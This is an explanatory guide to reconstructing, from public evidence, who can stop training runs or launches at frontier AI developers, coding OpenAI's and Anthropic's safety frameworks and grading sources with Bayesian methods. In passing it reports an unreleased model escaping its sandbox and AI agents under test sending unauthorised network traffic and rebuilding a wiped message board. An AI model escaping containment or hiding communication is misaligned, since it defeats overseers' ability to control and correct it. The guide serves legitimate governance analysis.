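# How to work out from public evidence who can stop a training run or a launch at a frontier AI developer

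## What a control chain is and what a map of one must show

A frontier AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training is a long and expensive computation that adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well. Before, during and after training, people at the company have to decide whether to go ahead, whether their own staff may use the model, and whether to offer it to the public. They decide in private, and outsiders see the results when a product appears, a date slips or a journalist learns of a pause. For example, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a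 developer runs its tests.

A control chain is the set of linked people and bodies who can order, block, reverse or overrule a decision, together with the information that reaches each of them. An authority map is an analyst's written reconstruction of a control chain, with a source, a date and a degree of confidence for every entry. The word "chain" is a little misleading because it suggests a single line of command. Several people can hold different powers over the same decision, and the person who makes the final decision on a launch may have no power over a training run. The analyst therefore needs to list the decisions and the powers before adding any names.

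### The decisions

Starting a training run commits computing power for a long time, so whoever allocates the company's computers has a say in it, whether or not any safety document mentions them. Continuing the run is a separate decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. If that becomes a rule, whoever reviews the documentation and approves continuing the run belongs on the map. A halt is an order that stops or pauses a training run, an evaluation or the internal use of a model.

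Internal use is easy to overlook because a company need not announce it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They think it likely that developers will keep a growing number of their most capable systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. A map that covered only public releases would miss such systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections.

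A launch is the decision to make a model available outside the company. Developers document launches better than anything else on the list, which is one reason maps tend to be lopsided. Withdrawal is the decision to take a model back, and whether a developer can do this depends on how it launched the model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. It cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, a limit that *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out in comparing AI models with cars. The last real chance to stop a downloadable model is therefore before launch.

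The remaining decision is to change the safety rules. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do when they find them. Whoever can rewrite the framework can remove the grounds for a halt without overruling anybody. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came near the threshold for critical cyber capability. This doesn't prove bad faith, since OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. But it is hard to tell a planned revision from a convenient one from outside, so a map should show who has to approve changes. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides. Under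 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of investors that elects a majority of the board.

### The powers

A person or body can hold any of six powers over each of these decisions: to recommend, to decide, to veto (stop the decision alone), to reverse it, to appoint or remove the person who decides, and to receive the information it is based on.

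Most of the six appear in the appendix on decision-making in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risk evidence, makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or impose a different course.

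The April appendix doesn't mention a veto. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had written in an update on its voluntary commitments that the same board committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". If the committee can do this without anyone's agreement, it has a veto for as long as the delay lasts. The committee may have kept this power and the appendix left it out, or the February sentence may have been a loose summary of the board's right to reverse decisions. The two texts don't show which is true, so a map should record them separately, with their dates.

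The difference between recommending and vetoing matters most when people disagree. Suppose a company's five-member review committee finds that a new model gives real help to people attacking power grids, and votes unanimously against launching it. If the committee can only recommend, the chief executive can accept the risk and launch without breaking any rule. If it has a veto, the chief executive can launch only after changing the committee's mind, its members or the rule. If the chief executive can replace all five members before the planned launch date, the veto is effectively only a recommendation, so the map needs a separate line for the power to appoint. Had the committee voted in favour, the model would have launched in either case, and an outsider could not have told which power the committee had.

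### Formal and effective authority

One person or body can have the right to make a decision while another has the power to make it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In a control chain, formal authority is the right to decide under a document, contract or law, and effective authority is the power to make a decision hold in practice, whatever the documents provide.

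They explain the gap by differences in information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects, and the superior can always overrule. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project that suits the superior best. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since choosing without information could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore gets their way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board learns enough to form its own view of one launch in five (*E* = 0.2), while managers know what they want nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). The managers' choice then prevails 72% of the time and the board's 20%, although the board always holds the formal authority. In the other 8% of cases, nobody knows enough to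 act.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. They add in a footnote that company directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. A board that first sees a model's test results just before launch is in much the same position.

The model's prediction applies to safety decisions only where the board broadly trusts its managers. Rubber-stamping makes sense in the model because the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, good for the superior too. But a board that thought a launch might be disastrous, and did not trust its managers to judge the risk, could sensibly refuse everything it had no time to understand. Effective authority also has sources other than information. OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November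 2023, but he was back in the job within days.

Safety engineering offers a simpler check, which is whether a controller has both some action it can take on the system and some feedback on the system's state (Leveson 2026, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*). The controller can be a person, a machine or a layer of management. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of bad feedback. An indicator in the control room showed the electrical command sent to a valve, but the operators thought it showed the valve's position.

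Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief from a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that in May engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. For those two months, whoever could have halted the tests had the control action but lacked the feedback. The control action also proved weak. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but when testing restarted the agents built a new one within days. For every power to halt, an analyst should therefore try to find out what its holder sees, how early, and how the holder would learn whether the order had worked.

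### The form of an entry

An entry in an authority map has seven fields: the actor, the power, the decision it applies to, its trigger, the source, the date, and the analyst's confidence in what the rule was on that date. Here are five entries from the documents above.

| Actor | Power | Decision | Trigger | Source | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend | Launch | Any deployment within the framework's scope | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | High |
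| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Decide | Launch | As above | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | High |
| OpenAI's board | Reverse | Launch | "Where necessary" | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | High for the right; unknown for its use |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Veto (delay) | Launch of a major model | Unresolved safety concerns | OpenAI's update on voluntary commitments | February 2025 | Medium: the April appendix has no such power |
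| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Veto, if approval is compulsory | Development and launch | The company's risk assessments | Anthropic's policy | July 2026 | Medium: "approving" is on a list of duties |

Analysts tend to describe the trigger in too little detail, though a narrow trigger can make the rest of the entry mean much less. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. That commitment is real but applies only when Anthropic judges that it is ahead, so an entry reading "Anthropic will delay if risk is high" would be wrong.

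A map needs dates because the rules change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The late April version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, so a map from March was out of date by May. The OpenAI rows need the same caution because of the rewrite that began in August.

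As for confidence, one grade per entry is often too few. An analyst can be nearly certain that a right exists on paper and have no idea whether anyone could use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a test for that second part. They want developers to answer in public who can say no, and they accept an answer only if it contains four things:

- an identifiable person who owns the decision (a committee or a job title won't do);
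- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

They call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's decision-making appendix does badly by this standard. It is dated, but it identifies the decider by office, gives no count of challenged or reversed decisions, and records no stop.

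The test has limits for outsiders. Its designers wrote it for companies that choose to answer, and three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. A company can fail it by not publicizing a veto that works, so a failed test should lower an analyst's confidence but not turn the entry into a "no". Requiring one named person also fits boards poorly, because directors usually exercise their powers as a group. A high count of stops is ambiguous too, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, because it can mean vigilant supervision or sloppy work upstream.

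### Who uses a map, and what a bad one costs

Regulators are the most obvious users of such a map. California and the European Union now have rules on how frontier developers manage risk, and OpenAI (2026) published a governance document in May to explain how its practices correspond to them. An official who mistook an advisory group for a body with a veto would credit the company with a safeguard it doesn't have. After an accident, the same official would first question the people who gave the advice instead of the person who overrode it.

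Investors might count a veto that exists only on paper as protection against a disaster, or overlook a real veto that could hold back a product next year's revenue depends on. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, need to know where to send an alarming result. With a bad map, they send it to a group that can only make recommendations, and mistake an acknowledgement for action. Reporters write that a safety committee "approved" a model it had no power to reject, and so attribute the decision to the wrong people.

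Employees probably have the most to lose from misreading a control chain. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about breaches of the framework, and Anthropic's staff can report anonymously to more than one recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But an employee who misreads the chain may still take a complaint to the person whose decision it concerns, or spend a week persuading a body that cannot stop anything while the training run continues.

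Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish maps of their own governance, but concede that such a map also shows outsiders where to apply pressure. For decision records, they propose publishing the name of whoever made the decision and withholding the names of those who challenged it, so that a junior person can object without suffering for it. An outside analyst can follow the same rule.

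## Grading each source before using it

An entry in an authority map may deserve only limited confidence even when its source is respectable. OpenAI itself said in February 2025 that its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but that statement was still given only medium confidence. The reasons become clear from five questions that an analyst should ask of every source.

### Five questions

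A statement is worthless as evidence for a fact if its author had no way of learning that fact, however honest the author is. The people who drafted a policy know what it provides. An engineer on a training run knows that the run stopped, but may not know who ordered the halt. Whether the author could know matters most for accounts of closed board meetings, because few people attend them but many speculate about them.

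One test of a source is what its author gained by making the statement. Companies publish governance documents partly to reassure regulators, and people who quit may want to justify quitting. A statement that hurts its author is usually better evidence, but such statements are easy to misidentify. For example, a company that says it held back a model because it was too dangerous appears to be admitting a problem, but it is also advertising how powerful the model is.

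One way to grade a source is by what the speaker risks by lying. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks being sued. An executive who exaggerates in a podcast risks some embarrassment, and only if somebody can check the claim. The risk therefore depends on the claim as well as the setting. Lying about a launch date is pointless because everyone can see the date, but hardly anyone can check how a committee voted.

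A statement can describe a period years before it was made. Someone who testifies in 2026 about a decision made in 2023 is giving evidence about 2023 from memory, so notes made at the time are better.

Grading a source includes checking whether it describes a rule, such as "the committee can delay a release", or an event, such as "the committee delayed the release". Neither proves the other, since a committee may never use a power it has, or may stop a launch without written power to do so.

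OpenAI's February statement scores well on the first question because a company knows its own rules. It scores worse on the next two because OpenAI benefited from describing its oversight generously, and outsiders couldn't easily check the description. The statement is also older than the April appendix, which doesn't include the power. And it describes a rule, so it isn't evidence that the committee has ever delayed anything.

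### What each type of source is good for

Working out who can stop a training run or a launch requires evidence of rules, events and motives, and no type of source is best for all three. Motives matter because a halt ordered for fear of an accident looks the same from outside as one ordered to free computers for another project, and different people may have the power to order each. The grades here are rough judgements about a typical example of each type of source.

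| Type of source | Rules | Events | Motives | How it tends to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Strong | Weak | Weak | Lists powers that nobody may have used |
| System card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) | Fair | Strong on tests, weak on internal arguments | Weak | Leaves out models that never launched |
| Disclosure required by law | Strong | Fair | Weak | Covers what the law asks for and little else |
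| Charter, trust agreement or securities filing | Strong | Fair | Weak | Covers shares and board seats, seldom launches |
| Court testimony and exhibits | Fair | Strong | Strong | Follows the parties' dispute, often years late |
| Leaked internal document | Strong, if final | Fair | Fair | May be a draft, or one side's selection |
| Named former employee | Fair | Strong on what they saw | Fair | Goes out of date once the person leaves |
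| Reporting from anonymous sources | Weak | Fair | Fair | Hides how many people are behind it and what they wanted |
| Executive's public remark | Weak | Fair | Weak | Simplifies, usually in the company's favour |

A safety framework and a set of court exhibits can both be excellent sources and still be no substitute for each other. An analyst who has three frameworks but no account of an actual dispute has good evidence of the rules, but should leave the confidence for effective authority at "unknown".

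### The intelligence services' scale

Intelligence services grade the source and the item of information separately. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised the scale they use in the Second World War, and NATO uses it today. *Admiralty Scale* lists letter grades for the source: A is completely reliable, B usually reliable, C fairly reliable, D not usually reliable and E unreliable. F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability, so it is the right grade for a source with no track record and isn't a bad mark. Numbers grade the item: 1 is confirmed by other sources, 2 probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful and 5 improbable, while 6 means that nobody can judge its truth.

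Grading the source and the item separately allows for a reliable source that passes on a mistake and an unreliable one that happens to be right. OpenAI's February statement would be B3, because the company is usually reliable about its own rules but a later document does not support the statement. The letter should rate the source only on that kind of claim, because the same company might deserve a D on why it delayed a product.

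People find it hard to keep the two halves of a code separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe a 1968 study in which raters mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. In their own study, they showed 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people various codes without reports attached, and asked for several ratings of each. The analysts rated an A5 item as more trustworthy than an E1 item, but rated the E1 item as more likely to be accurate. A code alone can therefore give its reader conflicting impressions, so an analyst should write the reasons next to it.

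The scale also gives no guidance on how far a B3 should move anyone's opinion, or on what to do with three of them.

### Four tests from political science

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single cases. They check detailed evidence about the steps that led to an outcome against rival explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests, according to whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient for it, both or neither. These tests can be applied to the hypothesis that a company's safety committee can veto a launch.

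- A hoop test is necessary but not sufficient. The committee must hear about a launch before it happens. If its members learn of launches from the news, the hypothesis is dead, but hearing in advance proves little, since advisers hear in advance too.
- A smoking gun is sufficient but not necessary. Minutes showing that the committee stopped a launch the chief executive wanted, and that it stayed stopped for that reason, would confirm the veto. Their absence would weaken the hypothesis only a little, because the committee may never have objected.
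- A straw in the wind is neither. A press release that thanks the committee for "approving" a model fits a veto slightly better than it fits an advisory role.
- A doubly decisive test is both. If the committee voted no while the chief executive wanted to go ahead, what happened next would confirm one hypothesis and eliminate the other.

Even the last test depends on a precise hypothesis. If the company launched after the committee voted against it, the committee had no effective veto, but it may have had a formal one that the chief executive ignored.

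Collier warned against taking the categories rigidly. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop them because evidence differs in degree, not in type. They point to a supposed smoking gun from the literature that had a 20% chance of turning up if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. It was therefore four times as likely to turn up if the hypothesis was true, which is useful but hardly conclusive.

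### Bayes' rule in odds form

The "four times" is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule in odds form tells an analyst what to do with it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Fairfield and Charman add two important instructions. The rival hypothesis must be concrete, such as "the committee can only advise", because "the committee has no veto" could be true in too many ways for anyone to say what evidence to expect. The analyst must also treat the fact that a particular source made the claim as the evidence, not the claim itself. If a spokesperson announces that the committee has the last word, the analyst should ask how probable that announcement would be if the committee could only advise. Often it would be nearly as probable as if the committee did have the last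 word, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

In an invented example, an analyst thinks it equally likely that a safety committee holds a veto and that it can only advise. The prior, or probability before the evidence, that it holds a veto is 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. Three news articles then report that the committee has a veto. The analyst judges that each article had a 30% chance of appearing if the veto exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

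If the articles are independent, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds become 27 to 1, which is a probability of 27/28, or 96%.

If all three reporters relied on the same person, the second and third articles add almost nothing. Once the first article exists, they are about as likely to appear whether that person is right or wrong, so each has a ratio of 1. The odds are then 3 × 1 × 1, or 3 to 1, which gives a 75% probability that the veto exists. The chance that there is no veto is one in four, compared with about one in 28 if the reporters had independent sources.

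Cases in between are common. If the second reporter also saw a document that partly backs the story, the analyst might give that article a ratio of 1.5, which makes the odds 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%. In general, the ratio for each new item should reflect how much it adds to the evidence the analyst already has.

Even 27 to 1 is modest by Fairfield and Charman's standards. They suggest calling evidence decisive at about 1,000 to 1.

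### Finding a shared origin

Grading starts with a source's attributions. If an article's only source for a claim is another outlet, the article adds no evidence for that claim. Reports and papers need the same check. Rosenbacke and colleagues drew their account of the strange network traffic at OpenAI from a UN-mandated panel's brief, so an analyst who cited both would have only one source for it.

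When reporters don't identify their sources, the analyst can count the people who could have known. If the chief executive overruled the committee in a conversation with its chair, every account of it goes back to one of those two people.

Details also help show whether accounts are independent. People who observe the same event separately tend to notice different things and disagree about some of them, so accounts that agree on the main fact and differ on the rest are better corroboration than accounts that match. Three articles that give the same details in the same order probably share an origin. A shared mistake is even stronger evidence of this. If all three say a committee has six members when it has five, they almost certainly come from one person or one document.

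Accounts from several people can also have a single origin. A company may brief three reporters on the same morning, or two employees may repeat what they both heard at a staff meeting. In their analysis of a Chilean tax reform, Fairfield and Charman counted interviews with a finance ministry official and a former president as a single piece of evidence, because the two had presumably discussed it. They also describe an informant who tells a researcher in December what a newspaper printed in May, and who may have read it there.

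Readers can't tell from newsrooms' rules on anonymous sources whether two newsrooms talked to the same person. Without some sign that the reports are independent, it is safer to count them as having one origin. This will sometimes leave the analyst 75% confident when 96% was justified, but a later document or named witness can correct that. Counting too many origins is harder to notice, because each new copy of the story looks like further confirmation.

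### The objection that the numbers are invented

The probabilities used to grade sources are invented. Nobody has measured how often reporters write that a committee has a veto when it doesn't. Fairfield and Charman concede that there is no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into probabilities, and that numbers can hide vagueness behind "false precision". Giving a range doesn't solve this, because its endpoints are also guesses.

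Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, criticised the method on broader grounds, and Bennett, Charman and Fairfield defended it in *Understanding Bayesianism*. In a rejoinder, Zaks tested the method on a made-up murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. The evidence was a sighting of Adam's car near the scene, a restaurant receipt that seemed to clear Bertrand, and a voicemail in which Bertrand asked the victim to come to a nearby office. With equal priors for Adam alone, Bertrand alone and a joint plot, the calculation gave a 92% probability of a plot, although nothing linked the two men. Zaks rightly found this result alarming.

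But writing out the numbers also lets readers see where the 92% came from. Zaks made the car and the receipt exactly as probable under the plot as under Adam acting alone, so they don't favor either explanation. The 92% comes from the voicemail, which Zaks made twelve times as probable under the plot, and from a prior that treated an elaborate conspiracy as being as likely as a lone killer. With prior odds a tenth as high, the probability of a plot falls to about 55%. A critic would have had much more trouble finding the weak point in a paragraph that ended with "the evidence strongly suggests a plot."

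The same check works on the safety committee. A sceptic who gives each article a ratio of 2 gets 89% if the articles are independent and 67% if they share an origin. One who keeps the 3s but starts from a 20% prior gets 87% if they are independent and 43% if they share an origin. In both cases the number of origins changes the answer by at least 20 points, and in the second it determines whether the veto is more likely than not. An analyst should therefore count origins before arguing about whether a ratio is 2 or 3.

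This arithmetic is worth doing only for the few entries on which sources conflict or a reader might act. Fairfield and Charman's full analysis of one tax reform ran longer than the article it came from, which covered four reforms. If reasonable changes to the guesses would change an entry from likely to unlikely, its confidence field should be "unknown".

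## Reading safety frameworks and system cards for halt and launch authority

Safety frameworks are the best public evidence of a developer's rules, but only a small part of each one covers who has authority. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is 21 pages long, and its appendix on who decides takes up one page. An analyst still has to read the other 20, because some powers are described only there.

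### Coding the verbs

The procedure has six steps.

1. Take the version that was in force on the date of the decision. Saved copies go stale quickly. The version list kept by Anthropic (2026) ended at 3.3 when the company updated it on 26 May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.
2. List every actor, and count "we" as one. If "we" will pause something, nobody identifiable holds that power until another passage supplies a name or an office.
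3. Code each verb as one of the six powers (recommend, decide, veto, reverse, appoint or remove, receive information) and write down its object. A committee may decide one matter and only advise on another.
4. Note who appoints each actor and who can remove them.
5. Write down what is missing, such as what happens when two people who must both approve a launch disagree.
6. Compare the text with the version before it. Change logs help, but they can be terse. Anthropic's log describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere.

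Most of the coding is routine, and the table covers the wordings that come up most often.

| Wording | Power to record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends, advises, is consulted | Recommend | Whether the decider has to wait for the advice |
| Determines, makes the final decision | Decide | What the decision is about: a finding on a model's abilities is not a launch decision |
| Approves | Decide, or veto | Whether anyone can go ahead without the approval |
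| Reviews, oversees | Receive information | Whether the reviewer can do anything with the result |
| Is informed, is given visibility | Receive information | Whether the information comes before or after the decision |
| May reverse | Reverse | Whether anyone can still undo the action by then |
| "We will", or an order with no subject | Holder unknown | Whether another passage supplies the actor |

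Verbs also show how firm a commitment is. "Will" commits the developer to an action, "may" leaves it a choice, and "strive" commits it only to trying. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "will strive to recommend" steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A halt is about the most disruptive step the group could recommend, so this wording somewhat discourages the group from recommending one.

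### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, is still the one to code. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was planned, but the rewrite seems to be unfinished. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and the announcements from 7 October to 9 November on its news page, *Safety*, include no replacement. An analyst should check for a replacement before relying on version 2, and should also read OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal disclosure document, because OpenAI describes its practices across both documents.

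Here is the whole decision process, coded from Appendix B and the passages that add to it.

| Actor | Wording | Object | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | "approves" | The threat models behind the danger thresholds | Decide |
| Safety Advisory Group | "final determination" | Whether the framework covers a doubtful case | Decide |
| Safety Advisory Group | "determine" | Whether a model has crossed a threshold | Decide, unless leadership can overrule a finding |
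| Safety Advisory Group | "recommendations" | Safeguards, launches, changes to the framework | Recommend |
| Chief executive or designee | "all final decisions" | Launches and the remaining risk | Decide |
| Chief executive or designee | "appointed by" | The group's members and chair | Appoint |
| Safety and Security Committee | "given visibility", "review", "require reports" | Processes and decisions | Receive information |
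| Board | "may reverse", "mandate" | Any decision, "where necessary" | Reverse |
| Nobody named | "halt further development" | A model at the highest danger level | Holder unknown |

The group has more power than the word "advisory" suggests. It rules on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and models that haven't need no special safeguards, so its ruling determines whether most of the other rules apply. But the chief executive makes "all final decisions", and OpenAI doesn't say whether that includes overruling the group on this question. The members are themselves OpenAI leaders, and if they disagree, the chair can settle the group's position alone.

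Appendix B gives the power to reverse a decision to the full board, not to the committee that OpenAI said in February 2025 could delay a release. A delay happens before launch, when only time is lost, but a reversal comes after somebody has decided and may be too late.

The February statement was also made under the first framework, from December 2023, so it may describe an arrangement that the April text replaced. The committee's veto therefore belongs on the map at medium confidence until April 2025, and as "unknown" after that.

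In version 2, OpenAI sets no deadline for telling the committee about a launch, doesn't identify the chief executive's designee, and doesn't provide for holding a launch while the board reviews it. It also doesn't say who writes the Capabilities Report, the summary of test results on which the group bases its findings. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that whoever writes that report would have a good deal of effective authority.

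Comparing the versions explains part of this gap. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, the first framework set up a dedicated Preparedness team as well as the advisory group. Appendix B of version 2 gives that team no task. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Whether or not it did, OpenAI could have disbanded the team without changing the written decision process.

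OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks, although the first version of its Preparedness Framework had a Critical threshold for it. A highly persuasive model therefore no longer triggers the framework's process on that ground. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long critical commentary by thezvi, calls the company's reasons for the change "entirely unpersuasive".

OpenAI also gave up a fixed limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI used to re-run its capability tests with safeguards in place, so good safeguards could already lower a model's score. Still, release now depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group judges this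 and the chief executive makes the decision, so the chief executive has gained discretion.

### Training has weaker rules than launch

The appendix is about deployments. The group's duties apply to "each deployment in scope", and nobody has the stated task of approving the start of a training run.

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens an unprecedented route to such harm. A High model needs security controls during development, such as limits on access to the weights, and safeguards against misuse before launch. If it is High for cyberattacks, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The requirement to sufficiently reduce the risk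 of severe harm during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", applies only to Critical models.

Testing follows the same pattern. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. A model still in training gets them only if OpenAI's forecasts justify picking a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of the model) to test, and the text uses "we" for whoever picks it. This framework alone gives an analyst very little to put in the "continue training" row for any model below Critical.

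At the Critical capability level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt to further development until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's halt instruction doesn't name who must carry it out, so it can't be used to identify who holds that authority. It is also hard to check when the halt could end, because the framework's published examples of safeguards stop at the High level.

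That became a practical problem in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter controls and let the rest continue. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had designated Astra Critical, the first model at that level. It did so under version 2, before its planned update.

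On a lenient reading, OpenAI complied, because it had specified stricter controls and "cannot rule out" is not the same as "has reached". On a strict reading, there was no Critical standard on 7 August and all development of Astra should have stopped. The wording seems to me to favour the lenient reading slightly, but it supports either. Only the chief executive, who makes all final decisions, has a claim to settle the question.

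OpenAI's clearest halt power is in the monitoring system it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), not in the framework. A likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams, who "are expected to pause the activity" if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which models of a certain capability use tools. Staff on call therefore appear to have the power to pause some training runs, which Appendix B doesn't give to anyone.

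### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, seems to be the latest. Anthropic's decisions now centre on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which assesses all its public models and some internal ones. Staff draft the report and collect criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

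Much of this changed in February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced version 2.2.

| Matter | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two |
| When the board and trust hear of it | Before the company moves forward | "Promptly" after the two approve a Risk Report |
| Approval by the board and trust | Not required | Required when the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing |
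| Duty to pause training | Yes, if a model in training matches one whose required security is not yet in place | Only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Officer's power to limit training alone | Yes, for a model just below a threshold | No such provision |
| Changes to the policy | The two propose, the board approves, the trust is consulted | The same |

A launch appears to need approval from both officials. That strengthens the case for recording on the map that the Responsible Scaling Officer has a veto, but the entry should stay at medium confidence. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two disagree. It also calls the officer "a designated member of staff" without saying who designates them, and if the chief executive does, the officer's approval is a much weaker check.

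The trust gained one real veto, which applies when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in the two officials' decision to go ahead. This is the argument that AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk to the world, but that launching another adds little because competitors already sell something similar. In that case, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the officials find the risk acceptable on its own terms, they need neither body's approval. They also approve the report in which that reasoning appears, so in practice they have the first say on whether the trust gets a vote.

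A trust that suspects a problem can request an outside review, but reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the policy doesn't require a launch to wait for them. The board also only has to consult the trust when it amends the policy, so it could remove the trust's right of approval against the trust's wishes, although the trust elects most of the board.

Another gap is that Anthropic can launch models between Risk Reports. When it does, it must publish an analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and the officer's duties include approving "relevant" launches. Apart from the trust's regular briefings, the policy has no step for telling the board or trust about such a launch beforehand.

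The commitments on training changed more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to prepare internal procedures for pausing training, but the governance commitments in version 3.4 no longer include this requirement. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this is not an enforceable obligation.

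### When a rival moves first

Both companies have written down what they may do if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker protections. They reason that holding back does little good if the danger is already in the world.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area after it has "rigorously" confirmed what the rival did. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Fortune's summary, that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, is a fair account of where the clause could lead but leaves out these conditions. The clause is weak evidence of who decides because it assigns all the confirming and judging to "we", which leaves the power with the chief executive by default.

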